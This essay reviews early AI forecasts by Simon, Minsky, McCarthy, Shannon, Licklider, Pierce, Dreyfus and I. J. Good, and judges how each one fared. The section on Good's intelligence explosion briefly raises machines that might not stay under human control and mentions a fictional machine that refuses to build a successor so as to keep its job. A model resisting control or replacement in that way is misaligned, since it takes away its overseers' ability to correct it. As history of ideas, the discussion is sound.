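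Simon's forecast about jobs did better. Langlois thinks it holds up remarkably well, because people did move towards maintenance, design, management and personal service. He attributes this largely to economics, since it is usually cheaper to simplify a machine's surroundings than to build a machine that can cope with anything, which is why railway companies laid track. But Simon was partly right for the wrong reason, since in 1980 people also kept many of these jobs because no machine could do them at any price.

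### Minsky's lifetime and Minsky's generation

In 1961 Minsky said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was 33, so a lifetime of 70 years would have set the limit at about 1998. He lived until 2016, and a 20-year-old who heard him in 1961 would be 85 in 2026. The forecast is too vague to judge, partly because the date is unclear but mainly because he said only that machines "may" surpass us, which wouldn't be wrong if they didn't.

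He was much firmer in a 1967 book. He listed things machines could already do, such as playing games, learning to play them, handling abstract mathematics and dealing with ordinary language. He was convinced that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Later writers tend to quote only the second claim, but the first is more useful for judging the forecast because in it he describes roughly what a solution would look like and allows for a few exceptions.

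A generation is usually 20 to 30 years, which gives a date between 1987 and 1997. Minsky probably had the later end in mind. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported his prediction that computers would in many ways be smarter than people in thirty years, or by 1994. Minsky also told Burck that a machine capable of "a reasonable conversation" might exist in ten years, or in five if researchers worked hard, but that there might never be one if they loafed. Language models became capable of such conversation about half a century after the ten-year date of 1974.

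Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by 1997, but most compartments of intellect were still beyond machines, so Minsky's forecast did not come true within the generation he predicted. Whether it has come true since depends on how many exceptions "few" allows. The language models of the mid-2020s could converse, write programs and answer questions in most academic subjects, and a generous judge could say they fulfilled the forecast about 30 years late. But GPT-5 fell well short of the stricter standard of Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025.

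### Three to eight years

The most extravagant forecast of the period appeared in *Life* on 20 November 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978, there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and play office politics. It would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought the timetable a little wishful and that many of them asked for 15 years.

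Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, that describe a written rebuttal. He also cites an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up".

There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach wrote about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. He described watching it roll down a corridor at about four miles an hour, look into one room after another, and push a ramp up against a platform to reach a block. Bert Raphael, who helped run the project, told McCorduck that Darrach never saw any of this. The team was changing computers at the time and demonstrated nothing for him. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without help from Earth, given only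 the right equipment and some basic instructions. According to Crevier, the real robot could barely get along a straight corridor. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

The dates don't fit Minsky's other forecasts either. Three years earlier, he had predicted much the same thing within a generation. The article's account of his colleagues also doesn't fit Michie's 1972 survey, in which only 27% of computer scientists expected machines to reach the adult human level within 20 years.

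None of this proves that Minsky didn't say it. Careless reporting about the robot doesn't show that the article misquoted him, and his remark to Burck about conversation shows he was willing to name dates five or ten years off. The people who disputed the article all worked in the field it had embarrassed. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, so exactly what Minsky denied is unclear. In the 1997 interview Minsky recalled that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981. In Minsky's favour, he objected before any of the dates had passed, so he wasn't disowning a forecast that had already failed.

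The forecast was wrong, whoever made it, because no such machine existed by the end of 1978. But a fair record of Minsky's own predictions should either leave it out or mention the denial.

### McCarthy's ten years and five hundred

The forecast that people attribute to McCarthy comes from Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building "a fully intelligent machine in a decade". Moravec thought the goal had been plausible at the time. But he was writing 25 years later, and McCarthy could have aimed for such a machine without thinking it likely. If McCarthy did expect one by 1973, he was wrong. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy did start out about as hopeful as Simon and Minsky, based on Moravec's passage and on McCarthy's admission in 2006 that AI had turned out to be harder than expected.

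The earliest estimate Muehlhauser could find in McCarthy's own words is from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He called for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and thought it would take "five to 500 years". A year later he gave the same range for domestic robots.

Counted from 1977, the range runs from 1982 to 2477, so the forecast is still open and almost nothing could prove it wrong. It is also little help in judging when to expect the machine. If every year in the range is equally likely, the chance of success reaches 50% in about 2229. If instead each doubling of the waiting time is equally likely, so that 5 to 10 years has the same chance as 250 to 500, it reaches 50% after 50 years (the square root of 5 × 500), in 2027. McCarthy didn't say which he meant, if he meant either. The joke does contain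 a serious change of view, though. A programmer can try to estimate how long it will take to extend a working program, but nobody can predict when an Einstein will appear.

### Why small successes did not grow into large ones

Simon and Minsky both based their forecasts on programs that already worked. Simon wrote that because people could now write complex information-processing programs, they were acquiring the ability to replace human thinking and deciding in more and more tasks. This reasoning assumes that a method that solves a small problem will also solve a large one, given a bit more work and a faster machine.

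In a search problem, the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step, which computer scientists call the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a problem offers ten choices at each step, a computer can examine a million sequences a second, and a rule of thumb safely rules out half the choices every time.

| Steps | Sequences with ten choices | Time needed | Sequences with five choices | Time needed |
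|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second | 15,625 | 0.02 seconds |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days | 244 million | 4 minutes |
| 18 | 1 million trillion | 32,000 years | 3.8 trillion | 44 days |
| 24 | 1 trillion trillion | 32 billion years | 60,000 trillion | 1,900 years |

For a 12-step problem, the rule of thumb cuts the program's running time from 12 days to four minutes. The program would still need 1,900 years for 24 steps, though anyone who saw the 12-step demonstration might well expect it to manage problems twice as long. Faster hardware doesn't help much either. With ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times as fast gets only three steps further in the same time.

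Burck put the number of choices in a game of draughts at 10^40, far too many for any computer to go through. Arthur Samuel of IBM got round this with a program that stored past positions and how they had turned out, and improved how it evaluated new ones. By 1964 it consistently beat him. However, draughts has exact rules and every game ends in a clear result, so the program could always check its evaluations, which isn't possible in most human work.

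Much of that work also depends on everyday knowledge, which the early programs lacked. In 1970 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert were trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Darrach quotes Papert as saying that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, "she didn't have it for lunch". Given the source, Papert may not have used those words, but the difficulty was real. A child knows that "had" can mean "owned" or "ate", that people keep lambs, and that this lamb follows Mary to school, but nobody had ever needed to write such things down. Langlois makes a similar point about getting a midnight snack from the refrigerator, which is easy for a person because people ignore countless irrelevant possibilities without noticing them. A computer has to consider each one unless it is told that it is irrelevant.

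Researchers avoided both difficulties by working in simplified worlds. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) describes programs that Newell and Simon built for "toy" domains, such as games and school aptitude-test problems. A toy domain has few objects and few possible actions, so the search stays short and the programmer can supply every relevant fact in advance. This was a sensible way to study problem-solving, and Skinner rightly says that solving even tiny problems was a great achievement on the computers of the day. But success in a toy domain showed little about whether the method would work elsewhere, because the simplification had removed what makes ordinary problems hard.

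When the computer designer Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, the field seemed to be growing explosively. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, he recalled, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", and the methods didn't seem to work on larger and more complicated problems.

Edward Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan developed Dendral at Stanford in the 1960s to interpret data from mass spectrometers, the instruments chemists use to identify molecules. Skinner calls it AI's first significant success in a difficult scientific field. The program worked well in chemistry because it relied on specialist knowledge of the subject, but it could not be used for anything else.

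### The translation report and the Lighthill report

Machine translation was the first of these hopes to receive an official review. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". The American government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes.

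Darrach's article includes a sentence that shows a problem translators faced: "the dog in the window had hair but it fell out." The French word for "it" depends on whether the dog, the window or the hair fell out, and grammar allows all three. A translator picks the hair because hair falls out, while dogs don't usually fall out of windows. A program with only a dictionary and rules of grammar lacks this information.

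In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI in 1973. The government used it as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. At about the same time, AI funding fell at DARPA, the American defence research agency that had paid for much of the work of the 1960s.

Some of these cuts were made for reasons other than the forecasts. Skinner links the American ones to the Vietnam War, which led people to question defence research in general, and she thinks AI was making excellent progress when its critics were loudest. The Mansfield Amendment had also required DARPA to fund research with a military mission instead of basic science. The translation report is better evidence about the forecasts, because it compared a specific promise with what the programs could do. The researchers' own change of mind is better still, since they had strong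 reasons to stay hopeful. The histories that Muehlhauser read disagree about when the bad years began, and one describes 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", but they agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level intelligence would be to achieve.

### How much hype there was, and what the 1980s added

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. The dates are well supported, since Simon's and Minsky's firm forecasts all fall within them, and soon afterwards McCarthy was talking about a timescale of 500 years.

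The charge of exaggeration is only partly convincing. Muehlhauser's main examples are Simon's twenty years and the *Life* article. His suspicion of the article is fully justified, but Simon did mean what people think he meant. Later writers do go wrong when they assume that a few famous men spoke for everyone who worked with computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported the view of a US Air Force study group, which thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking "of military significance". Simon chose the same year for machines capable of all human work. Licklider himself expected people and computers to work as partners in the meantime, for a period that might last "10 or 500" years. Even Darrach mentioned that many computer scientists regarded talk of independent machines as "hoopla".

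A second wave of excitement came in the early 1980s over expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists to one narrow task. At the Digital Equipment Corporation, R1 worked out the components needed for customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and 500 more in development. Over the same years the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions. Japan announced a ten-year plan in 1981 to build intelligent computers, the United States set up a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

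Muehlhauser thinks this boom was about useful narrow programs, not human-level intelligence. Crevier, who lived through it, remembered thinking that broad artificial intelligence might be many years away but that expert systems would arrive soon. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but then warned of the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and assume that a practical, intelligent machine will follow. Researchers who remembered the 1960s also warned their colleagues. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott said that the more experienced researchers worried that expectations might be too high, and he urged the field to act to prevent an "AI winter".

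Muehlhauser also checked a collection of published forecasts and found only three individual predictions of human-level machines made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser says the collection is incomplete, and he found several forecasts it had missed. Japan's plan for "intelligent computers" also suggests that some people in the 1980s hoped for more than software for routine business tasks. Still, if human-level intelligence had been the main selling point, far more than two people should have predicted when it would arrive. The expert-systems boom disappointed many investors, but it is weak evidence about how well AI researchers predict human-level intelligence, because so few of them were predicting it.

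## Shannon and the contemporaries who doubted

Some of the people who knew the early programs best were much more careful about dates than Simon and Minsky. Claude Shannon is the hardest of these doubters to classify. He signed the Dartmouth proposal, built a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze, and said in old age that he had always been "on the machines' side". But he also came to suspect that the computers of his day were the wrong kind for much of what people do. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to need each other for an unknown length of time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the early successes were not evidence of progress towards human intelligence.

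### What the 1950 chess paper claimed

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained how a general-purpose computer could play "a tolerably good game". Shannon first presented the work in March 1949, when hardly any such computers existed.

Shannon began by ruling out perfect play. He estimated that there were about 10^120 possible games, and that a computer examining a million of them a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. (His figures imply about 10^106 years.) A dictionary listing the right move for every position wouldn't work either, because it would need about 10^43 entries.

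The computer would have to estimate instead. Shannon suggested a formula that gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king is worth 200, more than everything else combined, so checkmate outweighs any other gain. If White has given up a knight for two pawns but has ten more legal moves than Black, the formula gives −3 + 2 + 1 = 0, which means the position is even.

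Like later chess programs, the computer applies the formula to positions a few moves ahead and chooses its move on the assumption that the opponent will make the best reply. If White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies would leave White at +1, −7 and −6, White should play the first. Shannon warned that the formula is misleading in the middle of an exchange. When White has just captured a queen, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even if Black is about to capture White's queen in return.

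None of this was a forecast of a world champion, let alone of human-level machine intelligence. Shannon hoped that chess would lead to more important problems, and he listed eight other kinds of machine that he considered "possible developments in the immediate future". They included machines for designing circuits, routing telephone calls, doing symbolic mathematics, making logical deductions, orchestrating a melody and translating languages. The Logic Theorist was making logical deductions within seven years. Translation was much harder, as the American review of 1966 found, and took decades. The list is too vague to judge as a forecast because "possible" and "immediate" can be read so loosely.

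"Programming a Computer for Playing Chess" also contains better advice about method than Simon's talk of 1957. Shannon wrote that a chess program should suit the computer, which was fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition, rather than copy human players. Deep Blue won in 1997 in roughly this way. Shannon also predicted that a machine that played skilfully would force people either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'", and many people did the latter after Deep Blue's win.

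### The robot in 10 or 15 years

A much bolder forecast comes from *The Thinking Machine*, a television film that CBS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made for the institute's 1961 centenary. Lint Trap of History's *"The Thinking Machine" (1960)* (2025) dates the broadcast to 26 October 1960. In the film, a computer called the TX-0 writes short Western scripts by choosing among actions typical of the genre. The program counts each cowboy's drinks because drunkenness affects the gunfight.

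The scientists in the film disagree about the significance of such programs. One refuses to say that machines think until he sees a machine "producing genuinely new things". Another says he confidently expects laboratories to produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years, which meant between 1970 and 1975.

The second remark is sometimes attributed to Shannon, but the evidence is thin, and he is one of several possible speakers. The transcript of the opening identifies the speaker only as "Scientist 2". MIT's description of the film lists Shannon among the scientists who appear, along with Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program, and the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin. The Computer History Museum's catalogue adds Jerome Wiesner and Oliver Selfridge. Boing Boing's *Claude Shannon, Jerome Wiesner and Oliver Selfridge in a 1960s AI documentary*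 (2016) identifies the people in a short clip of such interviews as the three men in its title, but does not specify who said what.

The forecast was wrong, whether or not Shannon made it, because no robot built by 1975, including Shakey, came close to the robots of fiction. As with Minsky and the *Life* article, a fair record of Shannon's predictions should either omit this one or include it with a note that the attribution is doubtful.

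### A different kind of computer

Shannon was much more cautious at a panel discussion in 1961, also part of MIT's centenary. He said efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might require a different type of computer from any that existed. He imagined one that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" instead of long sequences of operations on numbers.

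In 1955 Shannon signed the Dartmouth proposal, which held that the main obstacle to machine intelligence was people's inability to write the right programs for existing machines. Six years later he suspected that the machines themselves were unsuitable. Simon based his forecasts on the rate at which programs were improving. If Shannon was right, that rate was a poor guide to when programs would reach the human level, because reaching it also required a machine nobody had designed.

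Despite his doubts, Shannon looked forward to people and machines "actually talking back and forth" and wanted this to happen as rapidly as possible, according to a 1963 *Vogue* profile described in *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of Soni and Goodman's biography of him. He gave three aims for his work: to give computers better knowledge of the world through senses, to find better ways for them to report what they know, and to let them act on their surroundings. He pointed out that a robot exploring the Moon would have to avoid falling into a hole without anyone telling it to, and that a robot housekeeper would have to avoid furniture in the same way. The programs of 1963 lacked these abilities, and he did not say when machines would have them.

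Shannon was sure that machines could eventually match people because he believed that people are machines. In 1980 he told an interviewer that the brain has about ten billion nerve cells and that if each one were modeled electronically, the result would act like a brain. If someone made such a model of Bobby Fischer's head, he said, it would play chess like Fischer. The argument may show that a thinking machine is possible, but it doesn't help predict when one would be built, since nobody knew how to make such a model.

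According to Soni and Goodman, Shannon did not expect a computer to pass Turing's test in his lifetime. He was right, since no program had passed an open-ended version by the time he died in 2001. Turing was too hopeful in expecting a program to do well at a five-minute version by about 2000.

### Four goals for 2001

In 1984 Shannon wrote down four goals that computer scientists might hope to reach by 2001: a program that was world chess champion, one that had a poem accepted by the *New Yorker*, one that proved the Riemann hypothesis and, "most important", one that picked stocks and beat the prime rate (the interest banks charge their best customers) by 50%. He added that success could begin the "phase-out of the stupid, entropy-increasing, and militant human race" in favour of the computer. The joke and his choice to call these goals are reasons not to treat the list as a confident forecast,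 but each item can still be checked.

The chess prediction came true four years before its deadline. It was a much easier prediction than Simon's in 1957, because programs had already reached master level by 1984.

The *New Yorker* had not accepted a computer's poem by 2001. In 2022 its website published verse by an OpenAI model, but as samples in an article about the program, which is presumably not the kind of acceptance Shannon meant.

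No program had proved the Riemann hypothesis by 2001, so Shannon's goal was not met on time. According to International Business Times, in November 2026 Lean specialists certified a proof by Levent Alpöge, who had worked on it with Claude. If that proof stands, a generous judge could call the goal met late, though one could object that Shannon wanted a program to prove the hypothesis and that Alpöge says he chose the approach himself.

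The stock-picking goal is too vague to judge. On the most natural reading, if the prime rate is 8%, the program has to earn 12% a year, but Shannon did not say for how many years. The American stock market did better than that every year from 1995 to 1999, so a program that bought a bit of everything would have passed. Soni and Goodman judge the four goals "about half right", partly because computers now carry out most of the world's stock trading, though carrying out trades is different from choosing good investments.

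Shannon's own success as an investor suggests that he had something harder in mind, because a program that invested as he did would have had to judge people. He told Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, that short-term price movements were very hard to predict, and that he and his wife studied companies' earnings and products instead. He thought the people and the product mattered more than the mathematics. His best-known investment, in a company called Teledyne run by a friend from his student days, had grown by 27% a year for 25 years.

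In the same interview he said that machines might be doing almost everything better than people "within a century or so", though they would take over highly intellectual work later than factory work. He could imagine people one day being to robots "as dogs are to humans". Two years later, in November 1989, he suggested a much shorter timeline. He told Horgan, in *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, that it was "certainly plausible" that machines would be beyond humans in a few decades, though computers were not yet at the human level even in raw processing, and matching human vision remained very difficult.

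The two remarks do not quite contradict each other, since something plausible within a few decades may also be possible within a century. Neither can really be proved wrong, because Shannon said only what could happen. But writers could quote the second to present him as an optimist, or the 1961 panel to present him as a sceptic. He never seriously doubted that machines would surpass people, but he doubted that existing computers were the way to get there, and he usually declined to say how long it would take.

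### Licklider's partnership and Pierce's warning

Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) uses a forecast about AI to argue for a close partnership between people and computers. The Air Force study group's date of 1980 left him 20 years. He allowed five to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, people set the goals, suggest the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work.

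If the partnership between people and computers began in 1965, it would end somewhere between 1975 and 2465. That range is nearly useless as a forecast of independent machine intelligence, but Licklider's plan did not need a better one. The partnership would be useful for ten years if machines overtook people in 1975, and far more valuable if they took 500 years. He expected the period to be intellectually the most creative in human history. Making a plan that would be useful whichever date was right was a sensible response to the uncertainty, and few of his contemporaries did so.

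John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories and a friend of Shannon's, was more openly sceptical. He gave the talk that Shannon discussed on the 1961 panel, and he later chaired the committee that found machine translation had achieved so little. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he also attacked speech recognition research, arguing that a machine able to type out whatever anyone said would need intelligence and knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's.

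Pierce was right about the systems of 1969, which could handle only small vocabularies. But like Simon, he assumed that a machine must do a human task by human means, and he concluded that a machine without general intelligence could not take dictation. By the mid-2010s, ordinary phones could take dictation fairly well without anything like a native speaker's general intelligence.

### Dreyfus and the tree that does not reach the moon

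Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years. Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell and Shaw had worked on the Logic Theorist, hired him to assess the field. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 1965.

Dreyfus started with the history of work on game playing, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition. In each field, he saw quick success with simple cases, then much slower progress or none. Researchers treated each slowdown as temporary, but Dreyfus thought that slowdowns in all four fields suggested a common cause.

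He then looked for the cause in how people do the same things. A chess master first notices that some part of the board looks interesting and only then starts to calculate, rather than running through thousands of moves. Dreyfus called the background awareness that directs this attention "fringe consciousness". He thought people also interpret ambiguous sentences from context, tell the essential features of a problem from the incidental ones, and recognise that two things are alike without first listing what they have in common.

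The programs of the day substituted for these abilities by searching through alternatives using rules of thumb, following exact definitions, and comparing lists of features. Dreyfus argued that such substitutes work only while the number of alternatives is small and someone has already decided which facts matter. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* he added that more rules would not solve the problem. A program that needs a rule for deciding which facts are relevant also needs a rule for deciding when that rule applies, and so on without end. People stop the regress because they are already in a situation they understand.

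A program's early success may therefore not be a step towards human intelligence. Dreyfus compared the researchers to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards reaching the moon. The climber does get nearer the moon, but can go no further than the top of the tree. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation and given up hope of doing it well.

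The fallacy is easy to misuse, because some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and anyone who dismissed it as tree-climbing would have been badly wrong. The test is whether the remaining difficulties are of the same kind as those already overcome. Aircraft needed more power, better control and stronger materials, and engineers had ways to improve all of these. The Logic Theorist needed a way to keep its searches from becoming unmanageably large and, for everyday problems, a way to decide what was relevant, but its success with short proofs provided neither.

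Dreyfus concluded that digital computers programmed in the existing ways had nearly reached their limit, and that further progress would need a different sort of machine, for which the only model was the brain. Shannon had said something similar in 1961, and Dreyfus later quoted him in support. Dreyfus did not claim to have proved that no machine could ever think.

### The replies, and what later systems did

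AI researchers were furious with Dreyfus. They were sensitive about how outsiders saw them. In 1976 Drew McDermott admitted, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that the field had "always been on the border of respectability". Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote the longest reply, a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He accused Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs he described, and objected that the faults of a few early programs don't show what computers can do in general.

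In 1965 Dreyfus pointed out that a ten-year-old had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program. Papert responded in 1967 by arranging for him to play Mac Hack Six, and Dreyfus lost. His critics treated the game as a refutation. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never ruled out a computer playing decent chess. He was right about what he had written, and a win over one amateur did little to answer an argument about general intelligence. But the game did show that chess programs were still improving, whereas his account of the slowdown had suggested they had stopped.

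Papert's general objection was sound. Dreyfus had good evidence that researchers' present methods would not lead to human-level intelligence, but much weaker evidence about what digital computers could ever do. For a forecaster in 1965, though, the evidence about present methods was what mattered. Simon had promised machines that could do any human work by 1980, using methods much like the ones Dreyfus criticised, and those methods stalled much as Dreyfus described. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but says he can't be confident.

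On chess, Dreyfus made the same mistake as Pierce. He doubted that a program could reach the highest level by searching through possible moves, because masters don't play that way. Deep Blue reached that level mainly by searching, without a master's sense of which part of the board is interesting.

Language is a more serious test, because ordinary conversation depends so heavily on context. The language models of the 2020s usually interpret ambiguous sentences correctly, translate them well and distinguish a text's main point from its details. They run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had thought unsuitable, but nobody gave them rules for deciding what is relevant. They are neural networks, which learn from enormous numbers of examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. In effect, programmers made ordinary computers imitate the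 kind of machine Shannon had imagined, one that works with patterns and similarities.

Researchers in the 1960s already had simple neural networks. In 1969 Minsky and Papert, two of the leading optimists, published a book proving that the simplest of these networks could not do certain things. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for such research soon fell to almost nothing. The book thus helped turn the field away from the approach that eventually overcame many of Dreyfus's objections. When neural networks came back into fashion, Dreyfus found them more promising than rules. But in 1992 he still doubted that a network would learn to generalise as people do unless it had something like a human body and human needs. Language models have neither, yet they generalise well enough to hold a conversation on almost any subject.

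## Good's intelligence explosion and his dates for it

Simon and Minsky expected people to go on writing better programs until machines could do everything. I. J. Good thought people would have to build only one good enough machine, because that machine would design the next. According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he had worked with Turing on early computers and was among the first advocates of Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. Between 1959 and 1970 he gave four dates for his machine or its consequences, and all four have passed. His argument about what the machine would do assumes that the machine exists and gives no reason to expect it in any particular year.

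### The argument in steps

The core of the argument takes up three sentences of the 1965 article. Laid out as premises and conclusions, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
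5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument has a gap before step 3. A machine that designs better than people do will produce something better than people could, but not obviously something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers closed the gap in 2010 by pointing out that people designed the first machine, so it cannot be better than the best machine people can design. A superior designer can therefore improve on it. This works for the first step, but it doesn't show how big the improvement will be, or whether later ones will be as big.

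The docility condition applies only to step 5. A disobedient machine could design its successors just as well, but people might not benefit. In 1959 Good wrote that the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1965 he valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". The condition is also harder to meet than it looks, since people would have to trust the machine's own advice on how to control it. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaves the condition out when he quotes the passage, as Good did when he restated the argument in his conclusions.

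Good answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual way of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical to stop at the human level, but thought it "fairly probable" that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this very optimistic assumption.

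### A machine modelled on the brain

In 1959 Good described two ways to build an intelligent machine. Programmers could analyse an activity such as chess and write instructions for it, as Simon and Newell did, or engineers could copy the structure of the brain, perhaps without understanding it. He expected the most efficient machines to combine the two, using an ordinary computer for the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed and a partly random network for the rest. By 1965 he believed the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

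His main reason was the difficulty of recall. A machine that knows 30,000 words might have to find the one most closely associated with several others. Those words form about 450 million pairs, and a computer that does one thing at a time must work through long lists to compare them. A brain does this almost at once because huge numbers of its neurons work simultaneously. Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating together.

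Good explained human recall with his subassembly theory, which modified an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb thought that a word or familiar idea corresponds to an assembly, a large group of neurons that are active together for up to about half a second. While it is active, the assembly tends to suppress activity in the rest of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Good added that when an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its smaller parts, the subassemblies, stay active, typically for about ten seconds. He thought two ideas remind us of each other largely because their assemblies share some of these parts.

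For instance, a person who hears "yellow", "fruit" and "peel" is left with three sets of active subassemblies. The assembly for "banana" shares parts with all three, so it is likely to become active next without the person having to search a list. Good also used the theory to explain why inspiration seems to come from nowhere. A new assembly can form from activity too weak to reach consciousness.

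If the theory was right, engineers could start without a full account of meaning. A suitable network would learn language from rewards and punishments, much as a child does. Good suggested giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, so that two neurons tuned to nearly the same frequency would be connected, and a closer match would make the connection stronger.

Good admitted that all this was speculative, and nobody built such a machine. But he was right about the general approach at a time when many researchers preferred explicit rules. Language models are also neural networks and run on chips that do many calculations at once, though they learned mainly by predicting text, and rewards and punishments came later in their training. The approach didn't help him predict the date, because he had no way to estimate how large a network would have to be or how long people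 would take to learn to train one.

### Twenty years, give or take a factor

Good gave his earliest date in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, which IBM published the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). His guess for "a really useful" artificial brain was "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13.3 and 30 years. Counting from 1959, the range runs from 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central date. It extends further after the central date than before it, which is reasonable because a project can run late by more than it can finish early.

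Good's guess applied only if someone built the brain within the next 100 years, which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He therefore allowed for a large chance, perhaps nearly one in two, that nobody would build it before 2059.

He weighed several considerations before giving his figure. One reason to doubt early success was that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, and a chimpanzee has almost as many. On the other side, he expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, as well as small and cheap. He also noted that evolution had been wasteful and blind, whereas engineers could select designs intelligently, and that ordinary computers had already simulated some intelligent behaviour. These considerations do not support a figure of 20 years over one of 10 or 100.

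The state of research on artificial neurons should have made him more cautious. The best-known design was Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network meant to learn to classify shapes. Good reported that Rosenblatt had replaced his early mathematical work and then said that the replacement was also incorrect. There was a "rumour" that a perceptron could tell squares from circles, but Good knew of no proper report of the experiments.

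Whether the forecast came true depends on what "really useful" means. Language models are really useful in the everyday sense, so by that standard the forecast was met more than 30 years after its range ended. But Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the "critical size" at which the explosion begins. No machine had clearly reached that point by December 2026, so the forecast failed in the sense he intended. If nobody builds such a brain by 2059, his condition will not have held, and the forecast will lapse rather than fail.

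Good also inferred from the idea of a critical size that there would be only "a very short transition period" between having no very good machine and having many exceedingly good ones. He valued research on ordinary computers because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. The transition has been longer than he expected. Language models were useful for years without setting off anything like the explosion he described in 1959, in which machines take over all the problems of science and nobody needs to work.

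### From a lizard to Newton by 1978

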